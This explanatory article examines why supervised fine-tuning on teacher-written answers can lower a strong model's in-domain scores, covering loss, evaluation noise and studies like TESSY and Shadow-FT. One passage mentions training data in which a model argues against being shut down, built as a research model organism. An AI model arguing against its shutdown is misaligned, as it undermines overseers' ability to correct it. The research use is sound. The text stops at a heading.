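# Why fine-tuning on reference answers can make a strong language model worse in the same domain

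## What fine-tuning on reference answers does to a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then adapt it with smaller rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce, token by token, reference answers to a set of questions, written by people or by another model. This usually raises the model's score on new questions of the same kind but sometimes lowers it, even when the answers come from a stronger model. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on programming solutions written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-8B then solved fewer programming problems than before.

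### Next-token prediction and the training loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

During SFT the model does no picking. At each position it receives the question and the reference answer up to that point, and the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is the number that training tries to lower. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, write it for one answer as

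$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the reference answer with its *T* tokens, and θ the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. They contribute about 0.1, 0.7 and 4.6, so the single unexpected token makes up 85% of the total.

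This sum does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong solution in familiar wording can have a lower loss than a correct one in unexpected wording. It also gives every token equal weight, so a token in an opening such as "Okay, let's see" counts as much as a token in the line of code that solves the problem. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding reference text, so it gets no practice continuing from its own output, as it must when it answers a real question.

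After each batch of examples, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. These settings vary widely between studies. Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, while *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one epoch at 0.00001. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate substantially limited the decline in general ability.

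Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights fixed. For each large weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the untuned model. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, a size found in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices of width four adjusts about 98,000.

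LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but it does not necessarily do less harm to the model. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and its best learning rate was about ten times higher. Those supervised runs measured loss but not test scores, which limits what they show here, because the loss can improve while the score gets worse.

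### Perplexity and entropy

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a given model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token.

- An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time.
- If both probabilities were 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.1.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction for the next token is. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of each token's probability times the negative logarithm of that probability.

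- With 97% on one token and 1% on each of three others, the entropy is 0.17, which is low: the model is confident.
- With 25% on each of four tokens, it is 1.39.

Entropy depends only on the model's prediction, whereas perplexity also depends on which tokens the text contains. A model can therefore be confident but wrong by the standard of the reference answer. In the 97% case, the reference answer might contain one of the three tokens at 1%. Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to tokens like this one.

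### Kinds of model, and where the answers come from

A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it is given. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) had to set explicit stopping points for base models because some answered a test question and then kept writing more questions. An instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. A reasoning model has also been trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer.

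"Untuned model" here means the model just before the fine-tuning in question. An untuned reasoning model may therefore have already been through a lot of SFT and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its developers rarely publish the data they used.

When one model writes the reference answers used to train another, the first is called the teacher and the second the student. The teacher is usually larger. Huang and colleagues note that most training of this kind has started from base or instruct students, with few attempts on reasoning models. There is therefore little evidence about reasoning models, which have the most ability to lose.

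### Overfitting and distribution mismatch

People often explain a fall in score by saying that the model has overfitted. Overfitting means that the training loss keeps improving while the score on questions kept out of training falls, because the weights fit details peculiar to the training examples.

Distribution mismatch is the difference between the reference answers and what the model would itself write in reply to the same questions, and it exists before training starts. The teacher may order its steps differently, check its work more or less often, or use different connecting phrases. Mismatch is easy to confuse with overfitting because the training loss and the model's score can fall together in both cases. The loss on held-out reference answers from the same source helps to tell them apart. That loss eventually rises under overfitting, but under a harmful mismatch it can keep falling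 as the model gets steadily better at writing like its teacher, even on new questions, while solving fewer of them.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that used LoRA to train several students on other models' replies to general chat requests, then tested them on mathematics. Some students did much worse than before. Removing the few simple maths problems in the chat data made no difference, so the drop did not come from memorising maths answers.

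A model fine-tuned for fifty epochs on a hundred of its own answers would be at serious risk of overfitting, even though there would be almost no mismatch at first between those answers and what it already writes. Stopping earlier or collecting more examples helps with overfitting, but fixing a mismatch requires different answers. Training on more of the same kind may only make the model imitate them more completely.

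### The in-domain drop and forgetting

The fall in maths after training on chat is forgetting, meaning a fall on tasks outside the domain of the training data. An in-domain drop is a fall below the untuned model's score on held-out tasks from the trained domain. For example, Ye and colleagues trained on factual questions about ten location-related topics, then tested on new questions about the same ten and on questions about fourteen other topics. A score below the untuned model's would be an in-domain drop on the ten topics and forgetting on the fourteen.

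Ye and colleagues found that models trained on 1,920 examples scored up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. Both groups were fine-tuned, so only a comparison with the untuned model can show whether either got worse than it was before fine-tuning.

Most published work measures forgetting, and some of it defines degradation in a way that excludes a drop in the trained domain. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) counts a model as degraded only if its score on the target task rises while its general scores fall by more than a set tolerance. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), general scores fell by 33.2 points on average as the trained skills improved. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested 7 models after legal and medical training. It states that such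 training is expected to improve performance in its own domain, and reports the in-domain results separately.

Forgetting studies are still useful, since the same mechanism could cause losses both inside and outside the trained domain. But they test remedies on models that were improving in the trained domain. All three models that Diao and colleagues trained on mathematics improved at it on average, by one point to more than twenty, while their general averages fell by 3.2 to 6.0 points. If a method prevents those general losses, that doesn't show that it would also prevent a drop in the trained domain. Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of loss in one experiment. They trained the student on coding, yet its coding scores mostly fell much further than its maths and science scores.

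### Telling a real drop from noise

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its scores vary by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score on right-or-wrong items as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of independent items. At 80% on 200 items, that is 2.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, or about 4 points here. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so a fall from 80% to 75% is well within what chance produces, and only a gap of nearly 8 points would be significant. Showing a 3-point drop in this way would take roughly 1,400 items. The LessWrong experiments used 200 problems per test, which is enough to establish their large losses but too few to measure small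 ones reliably.

Testing both models on the same items measures the change more precisely, because some questions are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out when each item is compared with itself. Harmon and colleagues count the items on which the two models differ, both those that were right before training and wrong after, and the reverse. Suppose the untuned model gets 160 of 200 items right and the tuned model 150. Two published averages can't show whether this 5-point drop is real, because that depends on how many items changed in each direction. If 12 items went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is 1.8 points, and the drop is probably real. If 30 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the same drop could easily be luck.

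Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same items is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the 80% example, it is 2.8 points instead of 4. Models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, and averaging over repeated answers removes much of that noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference for a model with 50% accuracy is 11 points when the scores are compared separately, 8 when they are paired by problem, and 2 to 4 when they are paired and averaged over repeated answers.

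Training itself adds noise, because a run with a different random seed or sample of examples yields a somewhat different model. Ye and colleagues therefore drew five training sets for each condition. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

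Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can be unfair however many test items are used, because fine-tuning shows a model what the task looks like and what form the answer should take, while the untuned model has only the prompt. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of a maths model beat the original by 27% on average, but that the gap nearly vanished once a round of reinforcement learning had made the original familiar with the task. A poor prompt for the untuned model can therefore hide a drop in performance within the domain. If the untuned model scores 70% with a poor prompt and 80% with a good one, a tuned model that scores 75% appears to have improved by five points when it has actually got worse by five.

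Finding the best prompt takes some searching. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) allowed 20 attempts per question and found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised one small Llama base model's score from 57% to 74% on school maths but lowered it from 62% to 46% on medical calculations. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings of models under optimised prompts agree only weakly with rankings under default ones. A sound test uses the best prompt for each model, chosen on questions outside the test.

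### The competing explanations

Researchers offer four explanations for the in-domain drop in performance, each with its own remedy. The first is that the reference answers impose an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which the model uses badly. The second is that training overrides what the model has already learned, because the loss makes its largest corrections where the model had assigned high probability to a different token. The third is that the drop may come from training with too many steps, or steps that are too large, on a narrow set of examples. The fourth is that reference answers that leave out the reasoning may train the model to skip reasoning it needs.

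Researchers disagree about which better predicts the damage, the quality of the reference answers or how unlikely their wording is for the model. They also disagree about whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped using it. Experiments conflict on whether training the model on its own answers avoids the damage.

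## How far performance falls, and why the starting model matters

The programming experiment by Huang and colleagues is the most detailed study of an in-domain drop. They collected programming contest questions from public datasets, discarded the original answers and had GPT-OSS-120B write new ones. The training set held 80,000 examples drawn from 37,000 questions. They used full fine-tuning for up to nine epochs because a shorter run might have made some of the methods they were comparing look worse than they are.

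They used four in-domain tests. LiveCodeBench is a collection of contest problems sorted by date. Its V5 set here covers August 2024 to February 2025, and its V6 set covers the next three months. LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench also contain competition problems, and Qwen3-8B solves far fewer of them. Each score is the percentage of problems that the model solves in a single attempt, averaged over several runs. Huang and colleagues repeated the training with seven kinds of reference answer:

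| Who wrote the reference answers | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-V6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (untuned Qwen3-8B) | 55.09 | 49.58 | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| Student; teacher picks the best of five attempts | 54.55 | 48.00 | 26.06 | 18.32 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.50 | 43.43 | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| Student writes the reasoning, teacher the final answer | 35.33 | 33.14 | 21.39 | 14.01 |
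| Teacher writes the reasoning, student the final answer | 47.90 | 43.43 | 24.36 | 12.50 |
| Teacher for half the examples, student for the other half | 45.51 | 40.57 | 21.95 | 11.85 |
| Teacher alone | 41.32 | 36.57 | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Teacher and student in turns within each answer (TESSY) | 62.87 | 55.43 | 36.69 | 25.43 |

After fine-tuning on answers from the teacher alone, the model's V5 score fell from 55.09 to 41.32, a loss of a quarter. Its OJBench score fell from 18.75 to 8.73, a loss of more than half. Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the V5 scores are whole multiples of 1/167, which suggests the test has 167 problems. At that size, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 5.4 points, and the V5 drop is 2.5 times that. A drop of 3.25 points, like the one on LiveCodeBench-Pro, could easily be due to chance on a test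 of this size.

The damage tended to grow with the teacher's share of the writing, but there were exceptions. The lowest V5 score, 35.33, came from training on examples in which the student wrote the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer. When the student wrote everything and the teacher only chose the best attempt, scores stayed about the same. Only TESSY, the method Huang and colleagues propose, raised all four scores. In TESSY, the teacher writes the substance of each answer and the student writes the connecting phrases.

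Even TESSY's answers lowered Qwen3-8B's scores after one epoch. The model returned to its starting level by the third epoch, and its OJBench score peaked at 26.08 in the eighth. The teacher's own answers left the model far below its starting point even after long training.

### A smaller training set

The programming data is narrow, with only contest problems, but at 80,000 examples it is not small. Huang and colleagues also ran a science experiment that meets all three conditions: little data, one narrow domain and a model already strong in it. They sampled 3,000 questions in physics, chemistry and biology and kept only answers that reached the correct result. After training on the teacher's answers, Qwen3-8B fell from 60.16 to 55.05 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

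Wrong final answers can't explain this drop, because the filter removed them. However, the standard error on 198 questions is about 3.5 points by Wang's rule of thumb. Averaging over several runs reduces it somewhat, but a five-point fall is still only suggestive. The programming run lowered the same science score to almost the same level, 55.81, with no science in its training data. Training on science therefore preserved the model's science score no better than training on code did, even though the programming run used far more data.

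### The same answers, different students

The teacher's programming answers helped another student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started well behind Qwen3-8B and improved on all four tests. DeepSeek had already trained this Llama model on answers from its reasoning model R1. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 40,000 examples instead of 80,000.

| Student, before → after training on the teacher's answers | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-V6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
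|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.09 → 41.32 | 49.58 → 36.57 | 25.35 → 22.10 | 18.75 → 8.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34.73 → 38.32 | 33.71 → 36.57 | 17.56 → 24.22 | 5.82 → 11.42 |

The two students started 20 points apart on V5 and finished three points apart. On V6 they finished with the same score.

Qwen3-8B-Base, the base model from which Alibaba built Qwen3-8B, improved too. But even after training on TESSY's answers, it scored 10.99 points below the untuned Qwen3-8B on OJBench. The reported gaps imply that the base model scored about 7.3 after training on the teacher's answers, close to the reasoning model's final score of 8.73. Huang and colleagues conclude that it is better to start from the reasoning model, because starting from the base model loses more performance than forgetting is likely to. That is clearly right for TESSY's answers. With the teacher's answers, the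 starting model made little difference to the final OJBench score, and the best choice was not to train at all.

These results suggest that long training on a fixed set of answers brings models of similar size to roughly the same level, regardless of where they start. The change in score is then that level minus the starting score. If the level is 40, a model that starts at 35 gains five points and a model that starts at 55 loses fifteen. A weak model has plenty of headroom below that level and can learn from almost any competent answer, but a strong model may have none, so training is more likely to hurt it than help. In maths, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B already did better than GPT-OSS-120B on the questions they had meant to use for training, so they trained the weaker Llama model instead.

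The starting score alone does not determine how much a model can gain from fine-tuning. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than Qwen3-8B, from the same family, and better at programming, but training on the teacher's answers still raised its score by 0.85 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 1.72 on OJBench. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from its greater capacity, which could raise the level a model reaches by imitation.

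*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) reports mixed evidence from two Polish models. Training on one set of long reasoning traces badly damaged the weaker model, PLLuM-8B, but raised the stronger Bielik-11B's score on a Polish reasoning test by 12.3%. On science questions, PLLuM-8B gained more than Bielik-11B (28.6% against 5.0%), which fits the headroom idea.

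### Training the base model and transferring the change

A base model learns easily from new answers but starts from a low level. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to combine the base model's ease of learning with the instruct model's abilities. They had found that tuning instruct models directly often achieved little. After one epoch on 2,000 examples from many subjects, the average score over maths, code and general knowledge tests fell by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.2 points, and three other models changed by 0.3 or less.

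Their remedy has two steps. They fine-tune the base model, which changes its weights from $W_B$ to $W_B^{+}$. They then add that change to the weights of the instruct model, $W_I$:

$$W_I^{+} = W_I + (W_B^{+} - W_B)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model and 0.510 in the instruct model. If training moves the base model's weight to 0.503, the same change of 0.003 is added to the instruct model's weight, which becomes 0.513. Training takes the same compute as ordinary fine-tuning, because only the base model is trained.

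Wu and colleagues also tested the method with LoRA on small, narrow datasets: 2,000 programming examples from Code-Z1, 2,000 maths examples from OpenR1-Math, and a smaller maths set called LIMO. The scores below are averages over three code tests for models trained on code and seven maths tests for models trained on maths.

| Model | Training data | Untuned | Direct tuning | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
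| Qwen3-8B | Code-Z1 (code) | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | LIMO (maths) | 74.5 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | OpenR1-Math (maths) | 74.5 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code-Z1 (code) | 50.9 | 41.5 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LIMO (maths) | 56.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenR1-Math (maths) | 56.8 | 54.6 | 58.0 |

Direct tuning lowered the in-domain score in all six cases. Shadow-FT beat the untuned model in five of them, but never by more than 1.2 points, so its main benefit is preventing the loss. The largest drop, 9.4 points in code, was for Llama-3.1-8B, which started more than 20 points behind Qwen3-8B. A model's room for improvement therefore doesn't reliably predict how much its score will fall.

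These Qwen3 scores come from runs without written reasoning. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason before answering. The directly tuned version scored more than 30% below the untuned model, while the Shadow-FT version roughly matched it.

Wu and colleagues think an instruct model's existing training interferes with learning. At the start of one run, its loss was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and the correction that training calculated was 3.25 times larger. In Huang and colleagues' programming runs, however, the reasoning model had a lower loss than the base model, yet it was the reasoning model that got worse. Comparing the models' training losses is therefore a poor way to predict which one will be harmed.

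The method assumes that a change learned by the base model will also work in the instruct model. Wu and colleagues justify this by measuring how close the two sets of weights are:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_B - W_I|}{\sum |W_B| + \sum |W_I|}$$

The value is 0 when the weights are identical and approaches 1 when one set is much larger than the other. It averages 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and is below 0.05 for every pair tested. This is weak support for the assumption, because the gap is just as small between a model that only continues text and one that follows instructions. A better argument is that the method still works when the transferred change is scaled. Multiplying the change by factors between 0.7 and 1.5 left Llama-3.1-8B's maths average between 59.1 and 59.9, compared with 56.2 without the change.

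Some models did well without Shadow-FT. Direct tuning on the 2,000 mixed examples raised Falcon3-10B's score from 57.04 to 60.08, slightly above the 59.71 it reached with Shadow-FT, but lowered Gemma-3-4B's by 6.8 points. Shadow-FT also needs a published base model, which some instruct models, such as Qwen3-32B, don't have.

### Medicine, law and agents

A small training set does not by itself cause a drop. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples were often enough to improve reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), training on 2,674 chemistry examples raised Qwen3-14B's chemistry score even in runs where the model largely stopped producing valid reasoning traces.

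In medicine, the same data can help one model and harm another. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, trained two models on m23k, a set of about 23,500 medical exam questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested both on three sets of medical questions, each in English, Italian and Spanish, making nine tests in all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on every test, by 6.7 points on average. Qwen3-8B, which had started with higher scores than Llama on every test, got worse on all of them, by 2.9 points on average.

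That fits the headroom idea, but the results from another dataset in the same study do not. Fine-tuning on Huatuo, whose answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised Qwen3-8B's scores on all nine tests, by 3.8 points on average, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on five. A strong model can therefore improve with one set of answers but not with another, even when both cover the same kind of exam question.

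The prompt for the untuned models in this comparison included two solved questions but told them not to reason, which made it easier for fine-tuning to beat them. When Ferrazzi and colleagues instead gave the untuned Qwen3-8B two examples with written reasoning, it averaged 67.5 across the nine tests. Their best tuned version, trained on about 34,000 examples of their own, averaged 67.1 with the same kind of prompt, so fine-tuning did not raise the average above what the better prompt achieved.

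Fine-tuning did help a strong reasoning model in a more specialised task. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to find and correct mistakes in clinical texts, using about 8,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Among texts that contained a mistake, the share in which the model picked out the faulty sentence rose from 72.5% to 81.5% in Japanese and from 83.5% to 90.9% in English. The 95% confidence intervals for both gains exclude zero. The model's ability to tell whether a text contained a mistake did not clearly change. DeepSeek-R1 had also written some of the mistakes in the Japanese test, so the model may have learned to recognise the kind of mistakes DeepSeek-R1 writes, though this would not explain the English gain.

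Results on medical exams and images are mixed:

- In *Tug of Watts* (2026), Qwen3-14B's average on medical question sets rose from 74.73% to 81.03%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained slightly less, from 68.56% to 74.21%, although it had more room to improve.
- In *MedEvo* (2026), training on a teacher's answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's average over seven medical image tests from 65.57% to 66.93%. The largest gains, 4.4 and 4.9 points, came on the two tests where it had scored below 50%. On SLAKE, where it had scored 76.80%, it lost 5.2 points.
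- *Med-CMR* (2025) compared medically tuned models that read both images and text with the models they came from. All of the tuned models did worse on multiple-choice questions.

The size of a drop also depends on how broadly one defines the domain. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning had improved several medical models, including MedGemma-4B, on exam-style questions, but that they did worse than their base models on tasks closer to real clinical work. This is an in-domain drop if the domain is medicine, but not if it is medical exams.

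In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models on up to 1,514 practice questions for the American bar exam, covering seven areas of law. They tried many combinations of prompt and answer format. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy across these combinations rose from 35.8% to 52.5% with 20 questions per area and then levelled off. Much of that gain came from learning the answer format. The grading software could not read about 30% of the untuned model's responses, and training on 20 questions per area cut this to below 5%. The best single combination scored 62% before training, 67% with 20 questions per area and 62% again with the largest set, but the test has only 200 questions, so that rise and fall could be chance. The weaker Llama 2 7B had more to gain, and its best combination improved from 42% to 49% with the largest set.

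Other legal studies report gains for some fairly strong models. Gemma-3-12B improved at predicting court verdicts in all three ways tested in *ALARB* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic legal cases. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, already a strong general model, got better at translating legal text into formal logic after one epoch of fine-tuning in two of the three configurations tested. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption* (2025), one legally tuned model barely beat its starting model, while another, built on Mistral-Nemo, improved clearly.

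Few comparable results exist for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Why2Speak* (2026) covers a model that has to decide when to intervene. Training it on the decisions alone improved its choices when it answered immediately. But when it reasoned first, training lowered its score from 0.536 to 0.367 on a measure that gives each type of decision equal weight.

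## The view that the reference answers impose an unfamiliar way of reasoning

A model's reasoning style consists of the phrases it habitually uses, the order and size of its steps, how it sets out a problem and how often it checks its work. Qwen models, for example, set out maths with headings and typeset formulas, and often do the same in ordinary chat. According to the style explanation, training on another writer's answers replaces the model's own habits with ones it uses badly.

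An unfamiliar style of reasoning could hurt performance because models learn to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning, practising entirely in their own style. SFT can then quickly change that style without giving the model any practice at solving problems in the new one. A teacher's style may also suit only a larger model, for instance because it skips steps that a smaller model needs to write out.

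Most of the evidence comes from the LessWrong experiments, which a group of researchers published in May 2026.

### Training on chat, testing on maths

The researchers trained several students with LoRA, including Qwen3 models of three sizes, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The training data was Alpaca, a public set of general chat requests, with replies written by a teacher. Teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, which is weak at maths, to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each student then answered 200 items from each of four tests:

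- IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions that the model answers with a single token.
- MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems graded by difficulty.
- A set of olympiad problems, which are harder still.

Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, though the loss varied widely by student-teacher pair. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. So the losses were concentrated on tasks that need long reasoning, where a slightly worse way of working would show most. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. Any damage that makes single steps less reliable would have the same effect, so this pattern alone doesn't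 single out style as the cause.

These losses are evidence about the in-domain drop only by analogy, because the training data was unrelated to the tests. Reference answers from the tested domain would change the student's reasoning there more directly, which could make the loss larger. But they would also show the student how to apply the new style to that kind of problem, which could reduce the loss.

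### Evidence that style is the cause

The researchers tested whether training had randomly damaged the students' weights. They trained students on a mixture of the student's own replies, with a "mode A" prompt, and the teacher's replies, with a "mode B" prompt. The trained students lost ability only in mode B, whereas random damage would have appeared in both modes. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students still showed this separation, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes.

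Huang and colleagues tried a separate prompt within the programming domain. They put a distinctive set of standing instructions before GPT-OSS-120B's answers when training Qwen3-8B on them, and used the same instructions when testing it. Qwen3-8B scored 14.01 on OJBench, compared with 8.73 without the separate prompt, and 24.65 on LiveCodeBench-Pro, compared with 22.10. Both scores are still below the untuned model's. (Their text assigns these two gains to the wrong tests, but only the assignment given here matches their main results.) The experiment does not fit the LessWrong result neatly, because the prompt that went with the teacher's answers was present at test time, so the student should have been in the equivalent of mode B and shown the full loss.

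Another LessWrong experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer with or without a written reasoning trace. The researchers trained them on the teacher's replies with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the tests. The models lost less performance this way. This fits the style explanation, because training never touched the text in which the models work out maths problems. It would also fit if training in one mode has little effect on the other, whatever the cause of the damage.

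Inoculation prompting tests the role of the teacher's style more directly. A prompt asks for the unwanted habit during training, so the model has less need to adopt it permanently, and the prompt is removed for testing. The researchers placed example replies from the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, before each training request. This reduced the performance loss in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but did much less for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. Ten control examples answered by Qwen3-30B never prevented the loss. The protection therefore depended on showing the teacher's own writing, but it was unreliable.

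Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-3.1-8B did much less harm than training on its chat replies, as one would expect if the harm comes from habits of prose. The researchers also had students answer chat requests in the voice of a pirate, then trained them on those replies under a normal prompt. The students' scores fell little or not at all, except on IFEval, which penalises this kind of change in wording.

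The pirate result suggests that unusual wording alone does not cause the harm, since a pirate voice changes the vocabulary a great deal. In that case, the student still decided for itself what each reply contained and in what order. If style is the cause, the harm probably comes from how the teacher divides and checks its work, much more than from its tone.

In the discussion under the post, the researchers added that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did not cause the loss. When the same teacher writes both answers, its style appears in both and probably cancels out. The method also taught less. The researchers could not use it to make a model talk like a pirate, which SFT does easily.

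The researchers describe most of these results as weak on their own but convincing together. They found that the teacher's weakness and the perplexity of its replies did little to explain the losses. They consider the strongest evidence to be that a little training on the student's own earlier replies usually restored its scores.

### Changing only who writes the reasoning

In the LessWrong experiments, changing the teacher also changed the content of the replies. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) held the starting content fixed in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They had GPT-4.1 answer advice questions with replies that showed concern for animals, and write a second set of replies in which the model argued against being shut down. Either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote each reply to make its reasoning more explicit. They trained the student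 on each version and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions.

The untuned model scored about 73 to 74%. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% with the animal data and 69% with the shutdown data. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 lowered its score to between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, did no more harm than its own. A strong teacher can therefore do little damage if it writes much like the student. Family and similarity changed together in this comparison, so it doesn't show which of the two matters.

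The result does not hold on every test. On 400 MMLU questions the versions did not clearly differ. On 400 maths problems all the trained models lost similar amounts of ability, whoever had rewritten the replies. This is hard to reconcile with the LessWrong experiments, where maths was the subject in which performance fell. The student's rewrites, though less damaging on some tests, also instilled the intended behaviour less strongly than GPT-4.1's did.

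In a separate experiment, De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 examples in which Claude Opus reasoned from a philosophy centred on impermanence. Its GPQA score fell from about 70% to about 50%. The trained model finished its reasoning less often, giving a readable final answer to about 71% of questions, compared with about 98% before training. It tended to fail on the harder questions, and the results suggest that a larger token allowance would not have helped. On the questions it did finish, it still scored lower than the untuned model did on the same questions.

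### Working from another model's reasoning

If a model reasons badly in an unfamiliar style, it might also struggle to continue reasoning that another model has begun. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this without any further training. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, started its trace with the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, and let it continue. On a set of maths problems that were hard for all ten models, none solved more than 9.2%. Models did no better with reasoning from the teacher that had written their training data than with reasoning from other models. Success on coding was higher, up to 47.3%, but most of the partial reasoning there already contained the answer.

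Li and Goyal also found that habits pass from teacher to student through correct answers. They inserted a piece of reasoning about a different question into a model's trace and measured how often the model recovered. Teachers that recovered poorly produced students that recovered poorly, even when every training example reached the right answer. Filtering reference answers for correctness therefore does not remove bad habits.

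Other results point the opposite way. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning. With the complete trace, the weaker models came close to the stronger model's score. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, much of this was copying when the weaker model had to answer at once. In 94.5% of successful cases, it got the answer right only once the trace had stated it. When the weaker models could go on reasoning, 88% of the successes came before the answer had appeared, so they were evidently able to build on another model's partial work.

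The choice of problems may explain the difference. Li and Goyal kept only problems that a model almost always failed, while Cheng and colleagues included many that the weaker models could sometimes solve alone. Foreign reasoning seems to help a model with problems it can almost solve already. Both studies also gave the model foreign text without changing its weights. Following foreign reasoning on one problem is easier than having to write every future solution that way, so a model could use the text well and still lose ability through SFT.

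### How TESSY mixes teacher and student

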